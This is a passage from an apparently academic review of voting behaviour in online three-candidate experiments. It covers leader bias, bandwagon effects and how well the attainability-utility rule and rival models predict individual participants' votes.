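Even with true winning chances in place of attainability, the product at α = 1 would be the wrong thing for most voters to maximize, because they benefit from a good winner whether or not they voted for that winner. It would be right for someone who is rewarded only for backing the winner. For example, a local official might be able to support one candidate in public, and get a job worth u(c) if that candidate, c, wins and nothing otherwise. The official's expected payoff from backing c is c's chance of winning times u(c), as long as the official's own vote hardly affects the result.

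The objections to the product itself don't apply to the official. Ties do not matter, so it makes sense to consider each candidate separately. Zero is meaningful because it is the payoff from backing a loser. Adding 100 to the value of every job but not to the payoff for losing would actually change the stakes and give the official a good reason to back a safer candidate.

The official would still need the true winning probabilities, which make q4 by far the best candidate to back. An official who used attainability with α = 1 and β = 5 would back q2 and give up nearly all of the expected payoff.

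For an ordinary voter, flat attainabilities can be an advantage. In the poll of 100 votes, q2 has 60 votes and a utility of 5, q1 has 30 votes and a utility of 10, and q3 has 10 votes and a utility of 0. Multiplying utility by the true winning chance leads the voter to desert q1 by mistake. With α = 1 and β = 5, the AU score is 4.5 for q1 and 4.0 for q2, so the voter stays with q1. The voter underestimates the leader's chance of winning, which offsets the error of treating that chance as a reason to vote for the leader. With β = 10, the scores are 4.0 for q1 and 4.4 for q2, so the voter deserts their second-placed favourite for the leader.

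## Voting for the poll leader over a close favourite

In the poll of 60, 30 and 10 votes, a voter whose favourite is second would not switch to the leader under either the calculus of voting or local dominance. In experiments, people with a second-placed favourite often do switch. Leader bias means voting for the poll leader even though the favourite is close enough behind that a vote for the favourite has a higher expected payoff.

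### Polls of three sizes

Tal, Meir and Gal (2015), in *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, collected 2,379 votes from 134 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each vote was cast in a separate election with three candidates, and each participant could vote in up to 20 elections. In each election, the software gave participants a random order of preference and showed them a poll before they voted. They earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing if their least preferred candidate won.

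The polls covered 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters. The leader was ahead of the runner-up by 3%, 5% or 7% of the leader's own score. The last candidate trailed the runner-up by half that gap, the same gap or twice the gap, or had half the leader's votes. One 103-voter poll, for example, gave the candidates 38, 35 and 30 votes. The software drew each of the other votes independently, using the poll shares as probabilities, as in the running example. Participants knew that the poll was unreliable but not how unreliable, and they saw the result after every round.

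The researchers expected nobody to vote for their least preferred candidate, but about 5% of votes were for that candidate. They classed the few participants who voted this way at least a fifth of the time as near-random voters. Another group always voted for their favourite. The table shows how the remaining participants, who were the majority, voted in the polls of 1,009.

| Favourite's place in the poll | Usual vote | Share who cast it |
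|---|---|---|
| First | Favourite | 92% |
| Second | Favourite | 70% |
| Last, with the second choice leading | Second choice | 73% |
| Last, with the second choice as runner-up | Second choice | 64% |

The drop from 92% to 70% is the main sign of leader bias, because a truthful vote had the higher expected payoff in both cases. The difference between 73% and 64% is a weaker sign. With evenly spaced payoffs, the expected gain from a compromise vote is almost exactly the same whether the second choice is just ahead of the least preferred candidate or just behind.

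Voting patterns were similar for all three poll sizes, and people voted much the same way in their first ten rounds as in their last ten.

The candidates' ranks mattered far more than the gaps between them. In the polls of 1,009, neither gap had a statistically significant effect on how often people compromised. This is weak evidence that the gaps don't matter, because only about a third of the 966 votes came from polls with the voter's favourite in last place, and those were spread over 12 combinations of gaps. In the polls of 103, people did compromise more when their favourite was further behind, but this effect almost disappeared in the polls of 10,007.

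An exact calculation gives a partly similar pattern. With these payoffs, a voter gains by deserting a last-placed favourite only if a near-tie between the other two candidates is more than twice as likely as all near-ties involving the favourite combined. Among 103 voters, poll scores of 42, 40 and 21 easily meet this condition, but scores of 35, 34 and 34 do not. Among 10,007 voters, every poll in the experiment meets it, so the gap no longer affects the best vote. The participants' behaviour is harder to defend among 1,009 voters, because they showed no clear response to the gaps even though a truthful vote was still best in the closest polls.

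### Why no near-tie justifies it

Suppose q2 leads the poll, q1 is second and q3 is last. Let a be the decisive-vote chance between q1 and q2, b the chance between q1 and q3, and c the chance between q2 and q3. With payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 cents, the calculus of voting gives these totals:

- q1: 5a + 10b
- q2: 5c − 5a

A vote for q2 is better only if c is greater than 2a + 2b. The voter would have to believe that the last-placed candidate is more than twice as likely as the favourite to be nearly level with the leader. But the favourite is ahead of that candidate in the poll, so no belief consistent with the poll's order can justify voting for q2.

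In the poll of 103, q2 has 38 votes, q1 has 35 and q3 has 30. Here a is about 0.071, b is 0.016 and c is 0.024. The total is 0.52 for q1 and −0.24 for q2. After the usual halving for ties, voting for the poll leader, q2, instead of the favourite, q1, costs the voter nearly 0.4 cents.

The argument depends on the payoffs as well as the poll. If q2 were worth 9 cents instead of 5, and q1 and q3 were nearly tied some way behind it, voting for q2 to stop q3 from winning could be the best choice. If q3 is worth nothing and q2 is worth less than two-thirds as much as q1, switching from q1 to q2 is never the best choice. In a real election, a voter might like two candidates almost equally and dread the third, so researchers can identify leader bias much more reliably when they set the payoffs themselves.

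### It matters who is leading

The 70% figure seems to combine polls led by the second choice with polls led by the least preferred candidate. In their 2018 paper, Fairstein and colleagues analysed a larger set of votes from the same software, cast by 595 people, and reported separate counts for each kind of poll. The table turns these counts into percentages and includes all voters, even the near-random and always-truthful ones.

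| Order in the poll | Votes cast | For q1 | For q2 | For q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q2, q1, q3 | 1,616 | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| q3, q1, q2 | 1,892 | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| q2, q3, q1 | 2,528 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| q3, q2, q1 | 2,168 | 36% | 45% | 19% |

When voters' favourite was second in the poll, their second choice got 44% of votes if it was leading and 9% if it was last. Their least preferred candidate got 15% when leading and 1% when last. Leading rather than being last therefore added 35 percentage points for the second choice, but only 14 for the least preferred candidate.

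The votes for q3 are the clearest evidence that voters were drawn to the leader, because q3 paid nothing and voters had no strategic reason to choose it. In these four kinds of poll, 90% of the votes for q3 came when q3 was leading. If voters had clicked at random, the share would have been about half, since q3 led in about half of these rounds.

Tal and colleagues labelled participants "near-random" if they gave at least 20% of their votes to their least preferred candidate, and described them as clicking almost at random. Some probably were. But with random preferences, the least preferred candidate leads about a third of the time, so someone who always voted for the leader would also meet this threshold. Excluding the group may therefore have removed some of the most leader-biased participants from the main results.

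The same three researchers gave leader bias much more prominence in the journal version, *Strategic voting in the lab* (2020). The 2015 paper called the behaviour "herding" and described two groups, near-random voters and always-truthful voters, as not voting strategically. In the 2020 version, only one group does not vote strategically, and the largest group shows both compromise and leader bias. The 2020 paper also analyses in more detail how this largest group's behaviour depends on the poll. In 2018, Fairstein and colleagues had already classed about half of participants as leader-biased, about 40% as compromising when their favourite was last but otherwise voting truthfully, and 10% to 15% as always truthful.

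### A vote that costs almost nothing

Leader bias cost voters very little money in these experiments. When the poll split 38:35:30, switching from a second-placed favourite to the leader reduced expected pay by nearly 0.4 cents with 103 voters, about 0.08 cents with 1,009 and about 0.0001 cents with 10,007. Tal and colleagues call the chance of a decisive vote "completely negligible" with 1,009 or more voters. That is a slight exaggeration, because the chance was about 2.6% when the leader was 3% ahead and the third candidate was far behind, though even then the switch cost only about an eighth of a cent.

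The small stakes gave people little reason to correct a habit, but they do not explain why the habit favoured the leader. If participants had weighed the cost at all, they should have abandoned a second-placed favourite more often in the larger electorates, where doing so cost about five times less (with 1,009 voters) or thousands of times less (with 10,007) than in the smallest. But Tal and colleagues saw very similar behaviour at all three sizes. Perhaps 0.4 cents was already too little to notice.

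An experiment could test this by paying $10 instead of 10 cents, or by reducing the electorate to a dozen voters. In Fairstein and colleagues' fitted model, voters gave more weight to utility in very small electorates, so people may be more loyal to their favourite there.

### The leader as an easy choice

Tal and colleagues suggest that some people treat the poll leader as a default that takes no effort to find, and that others treat their favourite the same way. Both were easy to find on the screen, which listed the candidates from left to right in order of preference and marked the poll leader with a glowing bar.

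The glow itself may have attracted votes. Researchers could test this by removing it or putting it on a random candidate. They could also time the votes, since people who follow a default should decide faster.

When voters' favourite was second in the poll, the leader got 44% of their votes if it was their second choice but only 15% if it was their least preferred candidate. If people had followed the leader by default, whatever their preferences, the two shares would have been equal. Most of those who followed the leader must therefore have considered what it was worth to them. The rule "vote for the leader unless it pays nothing" would be almost as easy to follow and would fit the figures better.

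### Chances read from the scores

Voters who confuse a candidate's chance of winning with the value of voting for that candidate might also vote for the leader. In these elections, a win for a voter's second choice paid half as much as a win for their favourite. A voter who multiplied each payoff by the candidate's judged chance of winning would switch from their favourite to the leader only if the leader seemed more than twice as likely to win.

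People usually judge the candidates' chances to be too close together to justify leaving their favourite for the poll leader. In Urminsky and colleagues' two-candidate study, people who saw that Clinton had 52.7% of the vote put her chance of winning at 59%, leaving 41% for her opponent. Her lead in vote share was proportionally slightly larger than a lead of 38 votes to 35. If the opponent were a voter's favourite, worth 10 cents, and Clinton the second choice, worth 5, multiplying each value by the chance of winning would give 4.1 for the favourite and 3.0 for Clinton, so the voter would stay with the favourite.

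The AU rule can still produce the switch if the voter gives the poll much more weight than utility. With 38 votes for q2, 35 for q1 and β = 15, α must be below about 0.47, which makes the exponent on attainability more than three times the exponent on utility. A low α describes the behaviour without explaining it, since it could reflect caution, a liking for winners or the attraction of a glowing bar.

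Weighing payoffs by the true chances of winning would not explain the behaviour either. With the same shares, a second-placed favourite has about a one in three chance of winning with 103 voters, but well under one in a thousand with 10,007. People who knew and used these chances would have stayed with their favourite in the small electorate and switched to the leader in the large one. They behaved similarly at all sizes, which suggests that they looked at the scores or the ranks and ignored the number of voters.

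Varying the leader's margin would show whether voters respond to the scores or only to the ranks. If they judge chances from the scores, more of them should abandon a second-placed favourite as the leader's margin grows. Tal and colleagues' polls could hardly show this, because the leader was never more than about 7% ahead of the runner-up. In later experiments by Fairstein and colleagues, at least one participant reported taking the margin into account, voting mainly for "who was leading except when it was a close race". But the participants did not always follow the strategies they described.

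### The wish to back a winner

People may also enjoy voting for the winner. Agranov and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why turnout stayed high when people expected to win comfortably.

Political scientists call a shift towards the expected winner a bandwagon effect. Morton and Ou (2014), in *What Motivates Bandwagon Voting Behavior*, review several possible causes, including contagious enthusiasm, pleasure in backing a winner, strategic voting, taking popularity as a sign of quality and resignation to an inevitable result. Participants in Tal and colleagues' experiment had no reason to take popularity as a sign of quality, because they knew exactly what each candidate was worth to them. Strategic voting also cannot explain why they would leave a favourite who was in second place.

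Morton and Ou's experiment separated the wish to win from concern for other people. They divided 120 New York University students into groups of ten, each split between supporters of party A and party B. Each student received $20 if their party won and $5 if it lost. Voting cost $2. The experimenters chose the winner by drawing a ballot at random, so every vote for a party raised its chance of winning, and voting for the opposing party always lowered a student's expected earnings.

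In some sessions, party A had six supporters and party B had four, so a supporter of B who voted for A could have been trying to help the majority. In other sessions, each party had five supporters, but B won only if two B ballots were drawn in a row. This made A the likely winner, although its victory would benefit no more people than B's. The table shows how often supporters of B voted for A in these evenly divided groups.

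| What students could see | Supporters of B voting for A |
|---|---|
| Secret ballots, no past vote counts | 0% |
| Secret ballots, past vote counts shown | 10% |
| Everyone's votes public | 1% |

When ballots were secret and students had past vote counts, some paid $2 to vote for the party that would give them less money. Only one round in eight counted for payment, so the fee cost 25 cents on average, far more than leader bias cost the participants in Tal and colleagues' study. Abstaining would have been cheaper and would have hurt their own party less. Small stakes alone therefore cannot explain their choice.

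The 10% figure comes from only eight of the 80 choices that supporters of B made. Most of their other choices were abstentions, so more than half the votes they cast went to party A. None of party A's supporters voted for B, and Morton and Ou report the difference between the two groups as highly significant. But their test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 160 choices as independent, although only 20 people made them. A few people keen to follow the winner could have produced the result.

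The results from public ballots are hard to explain by a wish to be seen on the winning side, which should have made bandwagon voting more common. Instead, it almost disappeared in the evenly divided groups. In the groups with a six-to-four majority, however, the minority voted for the majority party 11% of the time in public ballots, compared with 2% in secret ballots without past counts. Morton and Ou take this as a sign that some bandwagon voting reflects concern for others, or at least a wish to appear concerned.

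A private liking for backing winners would fit the pattern in Tal and colleagues' polls reasonably well. Some people would vote for the leader even if that candidate's win paid them nothing, and more would do so if it paid them something. Researchers could test this explanation by never telling participants who won. That should weaken leader bias if people enjoy having backed the winner, but not if they vote for the poll leader by default.

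Other laboratory evidence is mixed. Morton and Ou describe a 2001 experiment by Angela Hung and Charles Plott in which people voted one after another, each with some private information. Hung and Plott concluded that people followed earlier voters because they drew sensible inferences from those voters' choices, rather than from a taste for conformity. People did conform for its own sake when the experimenters paid them to.

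Bischoff and Egbert (2013), in *Social information and bandwagon behavior in voting*, had groups vote on whether to keep their money or donate it to a charity. They gave two sets of participants different but true information about how often people in earlier sessions had approved the donation, and the votes differed in a way consistent with bandwagon voting. In a separate experiment, Egbert and Bischoff, in *Voting Experiments*, found no support for bandwagon voting. People who favoured a donation expected others to favour it too, but the researchers attributed this to the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others share one's views. That effect cannot explain leader bias in Tal and colleagues' experiment, because the software assigned the preferences and the poll showed how others would vote.

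The effect also appears when people vote on causes they may care about. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between politically active organisations. Showing them polls raised votes for the most popular option by 7% on average. Votes moved away from the least popular options and also from those of middling popularity, and ordinary compromise would not easily explain the second shift. But the experiment had no fixed payoffs, so participants could also have taken an organisation's popularity as evidence that it deserved the money.

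A misleading poll can change votes even when voters have no desire to back a winner. In *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues ran elections with 375 participants in which polls carried information about the candidates' quality. Some groups saw only polls in which one particular candidate had the largest share. That candidate won more often than in groups with unbiased polls, and the effect persisted after 18 rounds. The biased polls distorted people's expectations about vote shares, so their choices could have been reasonable responses to bad information. This explanation does not apply to Tal and colleagues' participants, who learned nothing new from the poll about what a candidate was worth.

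## Which model predicts individual votes best

A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of votes in hindsight. A harder test is to tune the model to some of a person's votes and then predict the rest. Fairstein and colleagues ran this test in 2018 and again, with more data, in 2019. Most earlier experiments had compared models with group totals, which can hide what individuals do. For example, if 20% of votes are compromises, a fifth of the people may always compromise, or everyone may do so one time in five.

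### The 2018 test

The 2018 test used about 11,100 votes by 595 people from the three-candidate online elections that had revealed leader bias. The researchers set aside one of a person's votes at a time, fitted the parameters to that person's other votes, and predicted the one set aside.

The models tested were the AU rule, the k-pragmatist rule, the calculus of voting, local dominance and three additions. The first addition, leader-biased local dominance, differs from the original only when the voter thinks just one candidate can win, in which case the voter backs that candidate instead of voting truthfully. The second assigns each person to one of three types: those who always vote truthfully, those who compromise on q2 when q1 is last, and those who do that and also choose q2 whenever it leads. The third is a small neural network trained on everyone's votes. It took about 30 inputs, including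 the gaps in the poll and how often the person had made each kind of choice.

The researchers scored each model by its f-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect model. In polls with q2 first and q1 second, for example, the AU rule predicted 625 votes for q2 and was right about 465 of them, a precision of 74%. Participants cast 706 votes for q2, so the rule correctly predicted 66% of them, which is its recall. These give an f-measure of 0.70 for q2. Averaging the f-measures for the three candidates, weighted by the votes each received, gives 0.734.

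| Order in the poll | Share of votes | AU | Neural network | k-pragmatist | Three types | Leader-biased local dominance | Calculus of voting | Local dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1, q2, q3 | 15.0% | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| q1, q3, q2 | 11.1% | 0.903 | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| q2, q1, q3 | 14.8% | 0.734 | 0.697 | 0.610 | 0.626 | 0.691 | 0.389 | 0.389 |
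| q3, q1, q2 | 16.9% | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.695 | 0.657 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| q2, q3, q1 | 22.7% | 0.736 | 0.704 | 0.708 | 0.655 | 0.680 | 0.642 | 0.486 |
| q3, q2, q1 | 19.5% | 0.571 | 0.551 | 0.559 | 0.407 | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.414 |
| All polls | 100% | 0.759 | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.676 | 0.591 |

The AU rule predicted individual votes best overall and in all four kinds of poll where the voter's favourite candidate was behind. When the favourite led, all the voting models predicted a truthful vote and so scored the same.

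The k-pragmatist rule did remarkably well for a model that allows only three kinds of voter. Local dominance and the calculus of voting did worst. In polls with q2 first and q1 second, both scored 0.389 because they always predict a truthful vote there, but 44% of the votes went to q2.

The f-measure can exaggerate how much better one model predicts votes than another. In polls with q3 first and q1 second, the AU rule scored 0.722 and the calculus of voting 0.657. But of 1,892 votes, the AU rule predicted 1,442 correctly and the calculus of voting 1,439, again by always predicting a truthful vote. The AU rule correctly predicted 119 votes for q3 that the calculus of voting missed, but it was wrong about 116 truthful votes that the calculus of voting got right. The AU rule still scored higher because the f-measure gives credit for recognizing uncommon choices.

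In the other three kinds of poll where the favourite was behind, the AU rule also has an advantage in the raw share of votes predicted correctly. The table compares the rule with always guessing the most common vote in each kind of poll.

| Order in the poll | AU correct | Most common vote | Correct by always guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| q2, q1, q3 | 74% | q1 | 55% |
| q3, q1, q2 | 76% | q1 | 76% |
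| q2, q3, q1 | 75% | q2 | 65% |
| q3, q2, q1 | 57% | q2 | 45% |

Beating the neural network is a limited achievement for the AU rule, because the network missed patterns in the votes. Machine learning is useful here mainly for estimating how much of people's behaviour any model could predict. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) defines a model's completeness as the fraction of the predictable variation it captures. Always predicting a truthful vote would score about 0.45 in the 2018 data. With that as the floor and the network's 0.739 as the ceiling, the AU rule would capture about 107% of the predictable variation. That is impossible, so the network, which had a single hidden layer of three units, must have set the ceiling too low.

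### More data and a stronger benchmark

For the 2019 study, Fairstein and colleagues used four sets of votes, all from elections with three candidates.

| Dataset | Participants | Voters in each election | Rounds per person | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D32 | 187 | 1,000 | Up to 32 | 4,886 |
| D36 | 335 | 1,000 | Up to 36 | 9,478 |
| TMG15 | 437 | 8 to 10,000 | Up to 20 | 8,011 |
| TS16 | 144 | 12 | 40 | 5,760 |

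The researchers collected D32 and D36 themselves, with the same software and mostly the same payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 cents. TMG15 comes from the experiments that supplied the 2018 data, so a good result there largely repeats the earlier one. The findings of those experiments also helped inspire the AU rule, so D32 and D36 are more valuable evidence.

TS16 comes from a different kind of experiment, described in Tyszler and Schram's *Information and strategic voting* (2015). Twelve people took part in each election, everyone had to vote, and their votes decided the winner. There was no poll, so Fairstein and colleagues instead used the favourites of the other 11 voters, which participants could see. Those favourites are a poor forecast if the others also vote strategically.

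This time the researchers split each person's votes into ten parts where possible. They tuned the models on nine parts, predicted the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They scored the models by prediction error, the share of votes predicted wrongly. They also added the plain attainability model, which is the AU rule with α fixed at 1, so attainability and utility always count equally.

The new benchmark was a random forest that combined 100 decision trees. It had done better on D32 than five other machine-learning methods, including a neural network. Like the earlier network, it learned from the whole population. It could also pick up changes in a person's behaviour over time, which none of the voting models could do.

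The AU rule had a lower error than every other voting model in all four datasets. The differences were statistically significant, except for its lead over the plain attainability model in TS16. Leader-biased local dominance came second, ahead of the k-pragmatist rule, which had outperformed it in 2018. The calculus of voting and ordinary local dominance again did much worse.

The random forest predicted votes somewhat better than the AU rule overall, though not in every dataset. In D36, the AU rule made better predictions for about 100 of the 335 participants. Most of the forest's advantage came from a group of people for whom the AU rule did much worse. When the researchers trained the forest only on data from the person whose votes it was predicting, as they did with the voting models, its error rose sharply. Other people's behaviour evidently helps to predict a person's votes, and the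 AU rule, as fitted, doesn't use it.

### Where the AU rule goes wrong

The AU rule's error depended mostly on where the favourite stood in the poll.

| Order in the poll | D32 | D36 | TMG15 | TS16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1, q2, q3 | 8.5% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| q1, q3, q2 | 8.9% | 10.8% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| q2, q1, q3 | 22.4% | 26.1% | 26.8% | 25.4% |
| q3, q1, q2 | 20.2% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 33.8% |
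| q2, q3, q1 | 23.3% | 25.0% | 25.8% | 29.6% |
| q3, q2, q1 | 36.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% | 47.0% |

When the voter's favourite led the poll, the error was between about 5% and 11%, but those votes were easy to predict. When the poll order was the exact reverse of the voter's preferences, the error was between 36% and 47%. All three votes are common in those polls, and there is a reason for each: q1 pays the most, q3 is the most likely to win, and q2 is the usual compromise. The other models also predicted these votes poorly. The error stayed high even among people who finished every round and never cast a dominated vote.

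In most rounds of TS16, participants belonged to the majority group and their favourite was ahead. This raised the models' overall scores and left few votes on which their predictions differed, which may be why the AU rule did not do significantly better than the plain attainability model there.

A dominated vote is a vote for a candidate who is both less preferred and lower in the poll than another candidate. None of the voting models ever predicts a dominated vote, so these votes account for some of the errors. The people who cast them are also harder to predict in general. The AU rule was wrong about fewer than 18% of the votes of people who never cast a dominated vote, and almost 50% of the votes of people who cast more than two. Each additional dominated vote came with 1.6 to 3 errors, so these people's other votes must also have been unusual.

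In 2018, Fairstein and colleagues looked for another sign of randomness, inconsistent votes. A vote was inconsistent if the same person had not voted for that candidate in another poll where the candidate's score was at least as high and no rival's score was higher. Almost everyone whose votes the AU rule predicted badly had cast at least two dominated votes or at least one inconsistent vote. But most of the wrongly predicted votes were neither dominated nor inconsistent, so random clicking cannot explain all the errors, and a better model could still reduce them.

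#### When the worst candidate costs money

In D32, the researchers varied q3's payoff for 25 participants. The AU rule predicted votes less well when that payoff was negative than when it was zero. With a negative payoff, q3's utility stays below zero even after the rule adds its small constant ε, so the rule never predicts a vote for q3. Strictly, most of its scores for q3 are undefined, because a negative number raised to a fractional power has no real value. But participants sometimes voted for q3, much as they did when its payoff was zero.

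Fitting ε to each person as a third parameter removed the extra errors, because ε could then grow large enough to make q3's utility positive. This is more a repair than a success, since the original rule gave no reason to expect that a loss would matter so little. A higher payoff for q2 brought it more votes but had no consistent effect on the error.

#### What people said they did

Participants in D32 and D36 described their strategies afterwards. One tried to vote for whoever was "most likely to beat the candidate that would give me no coins", which resembles the k-pragmatist rule with k = 2. Others described strategies similar to the attainability model or leader-biased local dominance.

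People's votes often did not match their descriptions of how they voted. Some voted for their least preferred candidate even though they had said they never would, and the model that best predicted a person's votes was often not the one that person had described.

About 63% of those who answered in D36 said they had kept the same strategy throughout, 18% said they had changed it, and the other answers were hard to classify. The AU rule's error was about 24% for people who reported no change and 30% for those who reported one. In D32, the figures were 22% and 34%. People's reports of whether they had changed strategy were therefore somewhat informative, even if their descriptions of the strategy were unreliable.

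#### One rule or several kinds of voter?

The AU rule had the lowest total error, but it was not the best model for most people. Of the 522 participants in D32 and D36 combined, the AU rule was the best predictor for 129 and the k-pragmatist rule for 120, with ties divided equally among the tied models. Other models did best for about half of the participants.

Fairstein and colleagues consider two explanations. Either people follow different rules, or most follow something like the AU rule but cast too few votes for anyone to estimate α and β well. They lean towards the second. The AU rule can account for almost everyone's votes with some choice of parameters, and its error falls faster than the other models' errors as people play more rounds. Its advantage is also clearer among people whom at least one model predicted with an error of 20% or less.

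This isn't conclusive, because a rule flexible enough to imitate several simpler ones would also fit almost everyone and improve faster with more data. It would help to simulate voters who all follow the AU rule, with as many rounds as the real participants had, and count how often the k-pragmatist rule predicts a voter's choices best. If it does so for nearly a quarter of the simulated voters, there is no need to suppose that people follow different rules.

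### What the winning model has that the others lack

A better score for the AU rule does not show why it predicts votes better, because the models differ in at least three ways. Some use exact probabilities, while others use a rough substitute. The calculus of voting and local dominance consider possible ties, while the AU rule considers one candidate at a time. Only some of the models allow a voter to abandon a second-placed favourite for the leader.

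#### Following the leader

Leader bias has the clearest effect because the researchers tested local dominance with and without it. Adding it raised the f-measure from 0.591 to 0.706, about two-thirds of the way to the AU rule's score. Voters in the improved model still think about ties and use a set of possible results.

Most of the improvement came from two poll orders. Weighted by how often each poll order occurred, about 44% of the gain came from polls with q2 first and q1 second, where a vote for q2 is leader bias. Almost as much came from polls with q2 first and q1 last, where a vote for q2 is an ordinary compromise. Plain local dominance often misses that compromise because it predicts that a voter who is sure q2 will win votes truthfully.

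Unlike local dominance, the calculus of voting was never given a leader-biased version. If such a version did as well as leader-biased local dominance when q2 was first and q1 second, and performed the same as the original calculus elsewhere, the overall f-measure would rise from 0.676 to about 0.72, close to the k-pragmatist rule but still behind the AU rule. Much of the calculus's poor performance therefore comes from not allowing for voters' bias toward the leader.

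Comparing the votes each model can predict shows that the AU rule allows for leader bias in a particularly useful way. Suppose the three poll scores stay the same and only the voter's preferences change. These are four of the ways a person might vote when their favourite is behind.

| Order in the poll | Always truthful | Compromises when q1 is last | Always follows the leader | Compromises, and follows the leader only if it is q2 |
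|---|---|---|---|---|
| q2, q1, q3 | q1 | q1 | q2 | q2 |
| q3, q1, q2 | q1 | q1 | q3 | q1 |
| q2, q3, q1 | q1 | q2 | q2 | q2 |
| q3, q2, q1 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q2 |

The k-pragmatist rule can produce the first three patterns, with k = 3, 2 and 1. Leader-biased local dominance can produce the same three, and differs only in how a person's votes change when the gaps in the poll change. Neither can describe someone who follows the leader when it is q2 but not when it is q3. The three-type model includes such people, who made up about half of the participants by the researchers' count, but not those who follow the leader even when it is q3. The AU rule can produce all four patterns, so it also covers the people each simpler model leaves out.

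A model that simply assigned each person to one of these four patterns might predict votes nearly as well without using attainability, but Fairstein and colleagues did not test one. If such a model predicted as well as the AU rule, the AU formula would be a convenient summary of four habits rather than a description of how people weigh a candidate's chances.

#### Candidates or ties

Fairstein and colleagues conclude from the AU rule's success that people evaluate each candidate separately instead of thinking about ties. The rule beat leader-biased local dominance by 0.759 to 0.706 in 2018, but it also differs in having two parameters instead of one and in making predictions that depend on how much each candidate is worth.

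Judging candidates one at a time doesn't by itself produce leader bias. In a poll with 38 votes for q2, 35 for q1 and 30 for q3, the voter's favourite, q1, has more than a third of the vote, so its attainability is above 0.5. Because q2 is worth half as much to the voter, it would need an attainability above 1 to get their vote under the plain attainability model. Attainability can't exceed 1, so the model predicts a truthful vote whatever β is. The AU rule can predict a switch to q2 only because α can give the poll more weight than utility. The freedom to vary α may therefore explain most of the AU rule's advantage over the plain model.

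No two models in these studies are similar enough to isolate the effect of thinking about ties. That would require two models that assume the same voter beliefs, have the same number of parameters and make the same allowance for leader bias, but differ in whether voters judge candidates or ties.

#### Rough or exact chances

One test isolates the effect of using a rough substitute for probability. Fairstein and colleagues replaced attainability, the substitute in the AU rule, with the true chance of winning, and the predictions did not improve. They report this in a footnote and give no scores.

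The proxy was therefore no worse than the true winning chance, but it wasn't necessarily better, because the two versions may have been hard to tell apart. The exponents in the AU rule can flatten the true chances until they act much like attainabilities. In the five-candidate example, q4 is 92 times as likely to win as q2. With true chances, the rule still gives the vote to q2 once α exceeds about 1.6, and to q1 once it exceeds about 1.98. Attainability with β = 5 produces the same three votes as α rises, but at different values of α. Fitting α to each person, as the researchers did, partly removes this difference.

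Every election in D32 and D36 had 1,000 voters, so the true winning chance was a fixed function of the shares, and a flexible curve could approximate it. Polls of different sizes would distinguish the models better, since only the true winning chance depends on the number of voters.

### Could the ranking be an accident of the method?

#### The extra parameter

The AU rule has two adjustable numbers for each person, while most of its rivals have one, so it can more easily fit chance patterns in the data. Testing on unseen votes is meant to deal with this, because a model that has fitted such patterns will predict those votes badly. The table compares each model's score in the 2018 study on the votes used to fit it with its score on votes the researchers had set aside.

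| Model | Same votes | Unseen votes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU | 0.841 | 0.759 | 0.082 |
| Leader-biased local dominance | 0.795 | 0.706 | 0.089 |
| Neural network | 0.784 | 0.739 | 0.045 |
| k-pragmatist | 0.781 | 0.729 | 0.052 |
| Three types | 0.720 | 0.708 | 0.012 |
| Calculus of voting | 0.708 | 0.676 | 0.032 |
| Local dominance | 0.671 | 0.591 | 0.080 |

The AU rule's lead over the k-pragmatist rule falls by half, from 0.060 to 0.030, so some of that lead came from the AU rule's flexibility. But it stays ahead, so the extra parameter is not just fitting noise. Leader-biased local dominance loses even more although it has only one parameter, which shows that the number of parameters is a crude measure of flexibility.

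Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a more direct measure of a model's flexibility. They generate random data that obey a few basic restrictions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and test how well the model fits the data. If a model can fit almost anything, its success with real data is less informative.

A simple count gives some idea of how the AU rule would fare. Suppose that people never cast dominated votes and that their votes depend only on the order of the poll. They then have two options in three of the poll orders where the favourite is behind and three options in the reversed order, giving 24 possible patterns. For fixed scores and payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 cents, the k-pragmatist rule can produce three of these patterns and the AU rule can produce seven. The AU rule is more flexible by this count, but it still rules out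 17 patterns, including compromising only when the least preferred candidate is leading.

The AU rule also contains the plain attainability model as a special case. According to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), which extends this line of work, a more general model's form can never make it more restrictive than its special case. The AU rule is therefore worth using only if it predicts better than the plain model, which it did in three of four datasets.

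#### Models that never make mistakes

Every voting model in the comparison is deterministic, so it predicts the same vote whenever the poll and utilities are the same. Real people sometimes click the wrong bar, lose interest or change their minds. The comparison leaves out quantal response models, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, because these models are easier to test on groups than on individuals.

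Even if the calculus of voting allowed for random mistakes, it would not predict the votes people actually cast. Participants could easily have made such mistakes, including voting for the rival of a second-placed favourite, because choosing the wrong candidate cost them only a fraction of a cent. But in the 38:35:30 poll with 103 voters, the expected-utility totals are 0.52 for q1, −0.24 for q2 and −0.28 for q3. Because q2 and q3 are almost equally bad, someone who sometimes errs should choose them about equally often. When q3 is far behind, a mistaken vote for q3 does less harm than one for q2, since it changes nothing. Yet in polls with the candidates in this order, q2 got 44% of the votes and q3 got 1%.

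Adding random error to the models would still improve the comparison. A model that gives each vote a probability can represent a choice as nearly a toss-up, which it often is when the poll ranks the candidates in the opposite order to the voter's preferences. Fairstein and colleagues recommend combining rules like theirs with random error in future work.

#### A few cents a vote

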